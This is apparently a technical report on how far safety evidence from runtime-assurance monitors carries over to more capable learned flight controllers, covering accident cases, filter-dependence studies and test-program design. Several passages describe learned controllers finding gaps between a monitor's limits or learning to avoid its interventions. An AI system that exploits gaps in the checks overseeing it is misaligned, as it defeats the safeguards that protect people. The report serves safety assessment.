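But the second term still depends on $F_A$. A controller that fails 100 times as often makes that term 100 times as large, so the choice of controller stops mattering only if the monitor is certain to be perfect. The one-in-1,000 figure is also a measure of doubt about a single design. If that design does have a fault, it could miss far more than one failure in 1,000, and every aircraft with the same software would have the same fault. A single missed failure in testing would show that the monitor is not perfect.

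The bound also covers only detection. Littlewood and Rushby's monitor raises an alarm, and some larger system has to respond. To apply the bound to accidents, an evaluator needs a fallback that is also possibly perfect, or has to add the fallback's failures separately. If the fallback is a human pilot, the evaluator has to add the failures, because no one can prove a pilot perfect.

### Four conditions for carry-over

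**The limits must cover every relevant hazard.** Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but a faulty computer's commands were not reaching the pumps. An independent device checked for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

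A monitor can enforce its limits perfectly and still miss a hazard that those limits don't cover. In Hobbs and colleagues' plan, a minimum altitude removes the risk of hitting the ground, so the monitor only has to handle the other aircraft and the geofence. A proof for that monitor would not cover a successor controller that flies below that altitude.

A limit can also cause harm by being too strict. In May 1997, an American Airlines A300 was in a series of stalls when its roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but monitoring software treated the rate as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The software met its requirements, but whoever chose the threshold had not allowed for such violent motion. A controller that maneuvers harder than its predecessors is more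 likely to exceed a threshold that was set too low.

**The monitor's inputs must be reliable.** In October 2008, software on an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, failed to reject false angle-of-attack readings. The flight-control computers pushed the nose down in response to a danger that did not exist, injuring more than 100 people. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this software had no independently designed backup, so sensor processing can be a weak point even in a system with diverse computers.

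Protecting a controller's inputs can change how it behaves. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tests a filter for small drones with unreliable satellite navigation. The filter gives the learned controller a worst-case estimate of nearby traffic, which improves safety but makes the drone slow down earlier and more often, sometimes unnecessarily. Demand rates measured with clean data would not apply to the controller and filter together.

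**The fallback must recover from every state in which a trip can occur.** On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected in level flight, and the pilots could have kept the aircraft flying. Instead they pulled it into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people aboard died. The autopilot was conventional, but a VENOM F-16 also relies on a pilot as its fallback. Pilots can lose an aircraft even after a handover in level flight, so good results from easy handovers are weak evidence that a pilot would recover after a handover in a steep dive at negative g.

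**The controller must not be able to cause harm that the monitor does not cover.** In April 1994, two US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Both fighters were flying normally, so a monitor for load, altitude and separation would not have tripped, and a verified recovery maneuver would not have helped. These safeguards also would not stop a learned controller that flew perfectly but picked the wrong target. In the risk equation, $u$ represents accidents like these, which the monitor does not cover.

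### How the accident rate can rise with the same fallback

Suppose all four conditions hold well enough that the fallback fails on only 0.2% of demands. With an old controller that causes 0.01 demands per hour, failed rescues occur at a rate of

$$0.01\times0.002=0.00002\text{ per hour}$$

That is two per 100,000 hours, within the fighter target of three. If a new controller causes one demand per hour and the fallback is just as reliable, the rate rises to 200 per 100,000 hours, or one failed rescue every 500 hours.

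| Controller | Demands per hour | Chance that the fallback fails | Failed rescues per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2 |
| New, more demands | 1 | 0.002 | 200 |
| New, fewer demands of the same kind | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| New, fewer but harder demands | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

To get back to the old rate with one demand per hour, the fallback could fail only once in 50,000 demands. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 150,000 successful rescues in a row. The last row of the table is easier to overlook because the new controller would trip only a tenth as often as the old one, but it would have five times as many failed rescues.

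A more capable controller might cause fewer demands because it predicts the aircraft's motion better and corrects earlier. It can also learn to avoid the monitor's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot controllers that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

There are also good reasons to expect more demands. The best performance is often close to a limit, and Singletary and colleagues cite the growing need for maneuvers "on the edge" of the safe domain as a reason for building Guardrails. A mediocre dogfighter may seldom reach its maximum load at low speed, while a good one may do so in every fight. Through training, a controller can also find gaps between the limits, such as a turn that stays within the allowed load but uses up the airspeed needed for a recovery. People also tend to give a controller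 harder jobs once it has done well at an easy one.

### Controllers that come to depend on the protection

Training a controller with runtime assurance active can raise the demand rate, because the controller may never learn to stay safe on its own. Engineers still have good reasons to train this way. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that the controller then practices on the same protected system it will later operate, and that the filter can prevent safety violations during training.

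Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 controllers in simulation. They used three tasks (balancing a pendulum, and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions), two learning algorithms and up to four kinds of runtime assurance. They trained 10 controllers from different random starting points in each of 88 setups, then ran each trained controller 100 times with runtime assurance on and 100 times with it off.

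In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 meters from its target and had to arrive at less than 0.2 meters per second. The protection enforced speed limits that became stricter as the spacecraft approached. The table gives average results for two-dimensional docking with one learning algorithm, PPO, and a design that switches to a backup controller when a simulation shows that delaying the switch would leave the backup unable to keep the spacecraft safe.

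| How the controllers trained | Docked, protection on | Docked, protection off | Time steps with the protection acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without protection or penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 of 629 |
| Without protection, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 0.6 of 709 |
| With protection, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 of 483 |
| With protection, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 108 of 605 |
| With protection, learning from the corrected commands | 2% | 0% | 456 of 706 |

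Controllers trained with protection and no penalty docked 92% of the time with the protection on and 34% with it off. Hamilton and colleagues call this dependence and conclude that training with runtime assurance always risks it.

The comparison with the second row matters more for deciding whether the record carries over. Both groups succeeded equally often under the same protection, but one needed it on 0.6 time steps per attempt and the other on 137, more than 200 times as many. The controllers would look interchangeable from their success rates alone. One long intervention covers many time steps, so these figures don't count separate interventions, but the difference in how long the protection was active is still large.

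Training with the protection explains only part of the dependence on it. Controllers that had never trained with it and had no penalty for violations also fell from 73% to 27% when it was off. A penalty seems to matter at least as much. In three-dimensional docking with the same protection, controllers that lost reward for each intervention docked 89% of the time with it on and 92% with it off. In two dimensions, the same penalty did not prevent dependence. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of a larger penalty for later work.

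Some training setups never produced controllers that depended on runtime assurance. PPO controllers for the pendulum performed equally well with and without it, unless they had learned from the corrected commands. In the setups that did produce dependence, only some of the 10 controllers became dependent, and the only difference between them was the random starting point. Two networks trained the same way can therefore rely on the same monitor to very different degrees.

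A mission can also succeed while the controller behaves unsafely. Controllers trained without a penalty docked about as often with another kind of protection off (83%) as with it on (85%), but when it was off they broke a speed limit on roughly two-thirds of their time steps.

Later studies have found similar effects on other tasks:

- Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, compared ways of training robots to avoid obstacles. Controllers that had trained with only a filter did markedly worse when the filter was gone, while those that had also received a safety reward did not. A humanoid robot trained with both climbed stairs safely without a filter.
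- *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that disabling the protection and its penalty roughly tripled one measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed. In a separate pendulum experiment, researchers fixed the timing of the controller's commands instead of letting it learn the timing, and the protection then acted on 80.6% of steps.
- *FAITH* reports that controllers trained without the filter's effects performed worse under it and were slightly less safe, possibly because they proposed more unsafe actions.
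- *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes a controller for groups of three vehicles that collided in 98.3% of runs once researchers removed its filter. Extra training to imitate filtered behavior eliminated the collisions. When the researchers put 16 vehicles together without retraining, collisions returned in 2% to 13% of runs.

These tasks are simple and almost all simulated, and their percentages do not predict what a fighter would do. They do show that a controller can come to depend on its filter and that engineers can often train it not to. They also show that changing the filter is itself a risk, because an agent trained with one filter may behave differently with another. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation.

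An agent's dependence on its protection would do no harm if the monitor and fallback were perfect. On the X-62A, this dependence would be hard to miss because every safety trip disengages the agent. Guardrails makes smoother corrections, so a dependent agent could look excellent, and only a log of the interventions would show how much the protection had contributed.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

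The guidance software on the European rocket Ariane 5 is the best-known case of a component with a good record that failed on a more powerful vehicle. The software came from the smaller and successful Ariane 4. On June 4, 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited.

The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a routine that aligned the guidance sensors before launch. The routine had no use after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because Ariane 4 had once needed this to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767.

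Ariane 4's engineers identified seven variables that might cause an overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer. This was reasonable for Ariane 4 because its trajectory kept the values small. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, which made one of the unprotected variables large enough to cause an overflow.

The backup guidance unit shut down first, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. Both units ran the same software, so the backup could not protect against a design fault. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to full deflection, and the air loads tore the rocket apart.

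Ariane 5 reused the faulty routine from Ariane 4 unchanged. The routine relied on an assumption about the vehicle that was wrong for Ariane 5, so another hundred Ariane 4 launches would probably not have revealed the problem. Testing the guidance unit on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory could have exposed the fault, but the project did not do this before launch.

The comparison with a new learned controller is inexact because new software cannot change an F-16's physical limits or make it accelerate five times faster. But a new controller can use parts of the flight envelope that earlier controllers did not, which can give an unchanged monitor values it has never processed in flight. An evaluator should look for assumptions in the monitor that were true only because earlier controllers flew gently.

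### What kind of capability has changed

"More capable" can mean several things, and each leaves a different part of the record standing.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Better at the same task | Proofs for the monitor, and recovery tests from states the new controller still reaches | Demand rate, and the states in which trips occur |
| Wider authority | Evidence about the old hazards, if every relevant command still passes through the monitor | Limits, monitor and fallback for each new power |
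| Longer planning | Proofs and recovery tests for hazards within the monitor's limits | Hazards that build up over minutes or hours |
| Learning in service | Proofs that hold for every command, and physical recovery tests | Demand rate after each change, and evidence about the learning process itself |

The easiest case is a controller that does the same task better. If a new dogfighting agent flies the same aircraft against the same kinds of opponent, the physics of a recovery does not change. A modest number of flights can then show whether trips have become more frequent or begin in unfamiliar states.

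Less of the record carries over when the new controller has wider authority. On the Gripen E, Centaur chose maneuvers while conventional control laws flew the airframe. If a successor moved the control surfaces directly, those flights would provide no evidence about how well it did so. If it could also release weapons, the existing flight-envelope protection would not address its most serious errors. Littlewood and Rushby calculate risk as the failure rate multiplied by the severity of a failure, so risk can grow with authority even when failures are no more frequent.

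A controller that plans further ahead won't necessarily defeat a well-designed monitor. Guardrails always keeps a recovery available, so planning ten minutes ahead doesn't help a controller get past the limits it enforces. The danger is slow hazards that those limits don't cover. For example, a controller could stay within the limits throughout a long pursuit and finish without enough fuel to get home. By the time a monitor detected the low fuel, a recovery maneuver such as a level turn wouldn't help.

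Learning in service weakens the record most, because the controller keeps changing and the flight hours don't describe any fixed version of it. If the protection stays active while the controller learns, the controller could also become dependent on it during routine flying, after the test program has ended. An evaluator can still study the learning process. The Cessna Citation trials did this on a small scale, because the controller learned from scratch each time. Hamilton and colleagues' 10 controllers per setup served the same purpose, and their results varied enough to show that a single well-behaved controller is not a sound basis for judging a learning process.

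## Design a flight program that would support a stronger claim

A team that wants to measure a failure rate has to settle most of the plan before the first flight. The worked example is an uncrewed jet flown by a learned controller. A monitor checks terrain, geofence and structural load, and a fallback automatically makes the jet climb and then circle.

### 1. State the claim and the target rate

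A testable claim specifies the software, the missions and a rate, such as three serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Testing that rate directly takes 100,000 flight hours without a serious accident. The team can reduce the flying required by testing the parts of the risk equation, $A=dq+u+f$, separately.

Suppose the team allots two of the three accidents to failed rescues ($dq$) and one to everything else ($u+f$). If the fallback fails on at most 1% of demands, the controller may cause at most one demand per 500 hours:

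$$d\,q = 0.002\times 0.01 = \frac{2}{100{,}000}\text{ per hour}$$

About 300 consecutive successful recoveries would support the 1% failure probability, and 1,500 hours without a demand would support the demand rate. Each limit would have 95% confidence. The two 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%, so the product of the limits would have at least 90% confidence.

This approach requires separate evidence for $u$ and $f$, and the demands the team provokes must be as hard as the natural ones. The controller must also cause few demands to begin with, because at one every 10 hours the same target would take 15,000 recoveries.

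An evaluator can spot a badly stated claim by comparing the plan with the final report. If the team promised an accident rate but reported a count of completed missions, it has changed the claim.

### 2. Freeze the version

The freeze should cover the controller, monitor and fallback, along with their thresholds, terrain maps and flight computer. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, wants an impact analysis after any change to the computer that runs a trained model, so earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

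Freezing the software leaves known faults in place while the team collects evidence. Teams usually compromise by developing freely first, accepting that those flight hours will provide little evidence, and freezing the software only when the trip rate has settled. The team should also write down which faults would be serious enough to end the freeze.

Accidental software changes are easy to catch if every flight log includes a checksum. This is a short code computed from the software files, and it changes when any file changes.

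### 3. Define trips and demands in advance

Salako and Muhammad describe a way of labeling a monitor's decisions that would also work for an aircraft:

1. Log every decision the monitor makes, with the software version, the sensor inputs and the conditions.
2. Before flying, write a rule for when a trip is needed. The rule must not use the monitor's own output.
3. If the monitor left the controller in command and nobody intervened, apply the rule to what the aircraft did next.
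4. If the monitor tripped, simulate what would have happened without the trip, and apply the rule to that.

For the example jet, the rule might be that a demand exists if the aircraft would otherwise have come within 300 feet of the ground.

Logging only the trips would require fewer resources but would omit cases where the runtime assurance system should have tripped and didn't. Full logging is practical on at least some vehicles. In a large US trial of connected cars, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second with matching video, and analysts later classified alerts as valid, false or missed.

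Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't allow for wrong labels. The team can test its labeling rule by having two analysts label the same sample separately. Frequent disagreement would show that the rule is too vague.

### 4. Choose the conditions

At least 299 clean recoveries are needed to support a 1% limit with 95% confidence, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The plan below rounds this to 300 and divides the recoveries according to how often the team expects each condition to cause a demand. The shares are hypothetical.

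| Condition | Expected share of demands | Recoveries | 95% upper limit for that condition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High altitude, calm air | 40% | 120 | 2.5% |
| Hard maneuvering near load limits | 30% | 90 | 3.3% |
| Low flight over terrain | 15% | 45 | 6.4% |
| Strong wind and turbulence | 10% | 30 | 9.5% |
| Degraded navigation | 5% | 15 | 18% |

If all 300 succeed, the results support the 1% limit for this mix of demands, but not for any single row. Supporting it in every row would take about 1,500 recoveries. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly uses a separate failure probability for each situation when assessing machine-learned components in automated driving.

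The expected shares may be wrong. If degraded navigation caused 20% of demands, the limit for the real mix would be 4%. Flying 60 recoveries in that row instead of 15 would bring the limit back to 1%. This adds only 45 runs and protects the result against a bad guess about the condition that engineers probably understand least.

Within each row, the team should draw speed, altitude and attitude at random to avoid repeating the same few situations. An error in the shares will show up in early operation, when natural demands arrive in different proportions from the plan.

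### 5. Provoke the fallback on purpose

NASA's flights of an eight-rotor drone in Virginia are a good model for this step, although the supervised software was a conventional autopilot. Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe them in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. On the first 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, the safety system only logged what it would have done. On the next 54, it could make the drone hover, fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately.

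The team placed virtual buildings and crowds over an empty test range, so the drone could come within 50 feet of a "building", the distance that triggered a hover, without risking a real collision. In the two flights the paper describes in detail, the safety system responded to hazards 10 times. At that rate, five per flight, the example jet would need 60 flights for its 300 recoveries.

The same two flights show why the counting rules matter:

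- One of the events looked like a trip, but the autopilot's own failsafe had reacted to a weak radio link. The safety system deserves no credit for it.
- In another, the order to land was already waiting when the pilot reconnected the safety system. This tested whether the drone obeyed, but not whether the monitor would act in time during an approach.
- The pilot took control back after each maneuver began, and the team did not set out to test how well the autopilot flew it. For the jet's 1% claim, a recovery should count only once the aircraft is circling safely.

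Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual obstacles gave good verification results without achieving full validation.

Using a stand-in aircraft can reduce the cost of flight testing. In September 2025, the US Navy put a missile's automatic termination system aboard a crewed NASA airplane, which was then deliberately flown across virtual boundaries. The system issued the right commands after boundary crossings and after a simulated loss of GPS. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, put the cost at less than half that of similar traditional tests. They also value testing a safety system outside a weapons program's schedule, because the team can then find a failure, redesign and fly again without delaying the whole program. The flight tested the monitor but not the fallback, because the airplane did not carry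 out the termination commands.

Suppose one of the jet's 300 recoveries fails. The upper limit rises to about 1.6%, which is too high to support the claim. If the team doesn't change the software, it needs 473 recoveries in total, with no second failure, to support the claim. If it fixes the fault, it must restart the count from zero for the new version.

The team should choose between the two plans before flying. If it plans 299 runs and extends to 473 only after a failure, a fallback that fails on exactly 1% of demands will pass 7.6% of the time rather than 5%. Committing to 473 from the start, with one failure allowed, requires 174 more runs but makes a good fallback more likely to pass. A fallback that fails on one demand in 1,000 would pass the shorter test 74% of the time and the longer one 92%.

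### 6. Report every attempt

The team should publish the plan and its pass rule before the first flight, and afterwards publish the counts listed in the minimum disclosure described earlier. Abandoned runs need particular care because some may be failures. Suppose 300 runs succeeded and 40 ended early. If five of the 40 ended because the monitor was acting too late, the true result is five failures in 305 runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.4%.

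Full reporting can embarrass the team and takes analysts' time, but it lets outsiders check that successes, failures and abandoned runs add up to the number of attempts.

### 7. Decide what a software change invalidates

The team should make these decisions before it knows which evidence it would like to keep.

| Component changed | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
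| Learned controller | Demand rate, and recoveries from any new starting states | Recoveries from states already tested |
| Monitor | False trips, missed trips and recoveries | Demand rate, if the definition of a demand does not depend on the monitor |
| Fallback | All recoveries, and false trips if the monitor predicts the fallback's path | Demand rate |
| Flight computer | Timing tests, and a sample of recoveries | Proofs, if the new timing meets their assumptions |

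The last column is a starting point for argument. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) points out that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the specific vehicle it protects.

A short repeat test reliably detects only large increases in the fallback's failure rate. If a change raised the rate to 10%, 30 random recoveries would have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If it raised the rate to 2%, the chance would be only 45%.

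### Evidence from proof, simulation and recorded flights

Some demands are too dangerous to provoke in flight. A proof that the fallback works can cover them, but it assumes that the real aircraft, sensors and computer behave like the mathematical model.

Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt about that assumption matters. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a mishap at one in 10 million per mission, and an assessor is 90% sure the analysis is right. If it is wrong, the chance might be one in 100. The overall chance is then

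$$0.9\times10^{-7}+0.1\times10^{-2}\approx10^{-3}$$

Almost all of this comes from the 10% doubt, so a more impressive proof would barely change it. Strigini recommends "backup claims", which are weaker claims that would still hold if the main one failed. The 300 provoked recoveries could support one, because even if the proof were flawed, they would still put an upper bound of about 1% on the fallback's failure rate in the conditions the team flew.

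Simulation can supply far more cases. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), an FAA-sponsored study, evaluated a NASA system tuned for a small general-aviation airplane. The researchers built a recovery autopilot for it and simulated more than 60,000 conditions. The system protected the airplane in 98.5% of them.

That leaves about 900 failures, so this version would not meet a 1% limit. The random error in the 98.5% is only about a tenth of a percentage point, and another 60,000 runs would add little precision. The important assumptions are that the simulated airplane responds like the real one and that the mix of conditions resembles real emergencies. The 900 failures may be more useful than the percentage, because a flight-test team can use them to choose which conditions to examine.

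The team can check the simulator by recording its predicted ground clearance before each provoked recovery and comparing it with the measured clearance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance family described earlier, likewise used data from 279 scripted encounters, flown with the version for airliners, to correct and validate their simulations. These flights were not meant to prove that the system met its safety requirement.

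To estimate safety, developers simulate encounters drawn from a statistical model of real air traffic, built from nine months of radar tracks. Because near-collisions are so rare, developers may simulate extra dangerous encounters and give each one less weight, a technique called importance sampling. The resulting estimate assumes that the traffic model gives the right frequencies. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary service, and these flights showed that its alerts and tracking needed adjustment.

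The cheapest way to count false trips is replay, in which the team runs the monitor on recordings of ordinary flights and notes when it would have acted. The FAA-sponsored study did this with over 3,000 hours of position broadcasts from more than 8,000 flights. In more than 30% of the flights, the monitor would have acted unnecessarily, especially around airports.

That is at least 0.8 false trips per hour. If the example jet had the same rate, false trips would outnumber its permitted demands by 400 to one. Its budget for $u+f$ is one accident per 100,000 hours, and false trips alone would use it up if one in 80,000 caused an accident. The 98.5% protection rate does not reflect false trips. Retuning the monitor to trip less often could lower the protection rate, so the team would have to repeat both tests.

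Replay works only if the recordings contain everything the monitor needs, but position broadcasts omit much of an aircraft's state, including the controller's commands. Its results also apply to the learned controller only if that controller flies like the pilots in the recordings. The team should therefore repeat the count on the controller's own test flights, with the monitor logging trips but not acting on them. Neither count can measure missed trips well, because ordinary flights contain few situations in which the monitor should trip.

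### Staged release

The 1,500 demand-free hours are too many for most test programs, but some of them could come from early operation if the operator expands it slowly. Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast operation can expand, using self-driving cars as their example.

Their method starts with the probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous design fault. After a period of safe operation, it gives a guaranteed minimum probability of staying safe for $k$ times as long again:

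$$R=\min_{0\le x\le1}\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

Here $x$ is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. The formula assumes the worst-case fault, one rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to cause a failure soon. With $P = 90\%$ and $k = 5$, the result is 94%.

| Next stage, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 90% confidence in no mishap | Prior confidence needed for 95% |
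|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

Suppose the jet's operator is 80% confident in it and accepts a 10% risk of a mishap per stage. After 100 safe hours, the jet can fly another 300, and after 400 safe hours, another 1,200. The calculation treats a good system as perfect. If a good system has three accidents per 100,000 hours, the calculation understates the risk by about one percentage point in the 300-hour stage and almost four in the 1,200-hour stage. For systems that are unlikely to be perfect, Bishop and colleagues restrict this simple version to early operation.

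A growing fleet uses up its allowance quickly. In one of their examples, five vehicles operate safely for two years, which supports another 10 years of operating those five at $k=5$. If 10 new vehicles are added each month, the same allowance lasts about 10 months. If only three are added each month for the first year, it lasts more than 15 months.

The first stage has no past operation behind it, so it rests entirely on prior belief. With $P$ at 80%, the method guarantees only an 80% chance of avoiding a mishap. Experts have also been badly wrong about expensive, carefully checked systems. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, and their earlier paper notes that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

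They reply that nobody would authorize even small-scale operation without some belief of this kind, and the method requires decision-makers to state it. For short extensions, the belief can also be much weaker than the resulting confidence. An assessor who gives the system only a 50% chance of being free of dangerous faults can still be 95% confident that it will fly safely for another fifth of the hours already completed.

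The reply is convincing for small steps but not for large ones. In the bottom row of the table, prior and final confidence are almost the same, so past operation adds very little. A wrong belief could also still cause harm. The first stage should therefore take place where a crash would destroy an aircraft but kill no one, and the operator should treat a retrained controller as a new system.

### What current guidance asks for

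As of December 2026, no major aviation standard or policy sets a fixed number of safe flight hours that qualifies a learned controller for approval.

**ASTM F3269** is the industry standard for runtime assurance. The standards organization ASTM published it in 2017 and revised it in 2021, and a team should check for a later edition before citing it. Cofer lists architectures based on its principles among the tools for making machine learning trustworthy. The standard's safety argument depends on the quality of the monitor and fallback, so a learned controller's flight history adds little to that argument.

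**EASA's AI guidance** is unfinished. Its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning will follow. A separate concept paper from EASA (2026) addresses reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, but it is a proposal, and comments closed on August 12.

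Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude learned components from the two most safety-critical levels of software. It also won't accept less rigor for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. Limited operating experience is one reason for the exclusions, so flight history may eventually help change the policy, but it does not exempt an individual aircraft.

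In the United States, the FAA is reportedly starting with low-risk uses and using experimental and uncrewed aircraft to gain early experience. Its initial approvals will cover only models that stop learning before they enter service, which fits testing a frozen version of the controller. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which assessed runtime assurance among other methods, concludes that aviation still needs new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

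ARP6983, called ED-324 in Europe, will be the first joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE for developing aircraft systems with machine learning. In 2025, the committee writing it was aiming for June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the controllers in the flight record, is due in June 2027. The outline Cofer presented in 2023 covers training data, verification of the trained model and its installation on the aircraft, but it has no step that gives credit for hours flown.

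**US defense policy** relies more on judgment. The Air Force Test Center's safety policy lets reviewers draw on past experience when they rate a test's risk, so earlier flights can help a team get permission for the next one. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires realistic testing before use and new testing after later changes, to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. A team should confirm that this edition is still in force.

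None of these documents specifies how much a flight record counts toward approval, so a team should agree with its approving authority before the first flight on how much 300 clean recoveries would count.
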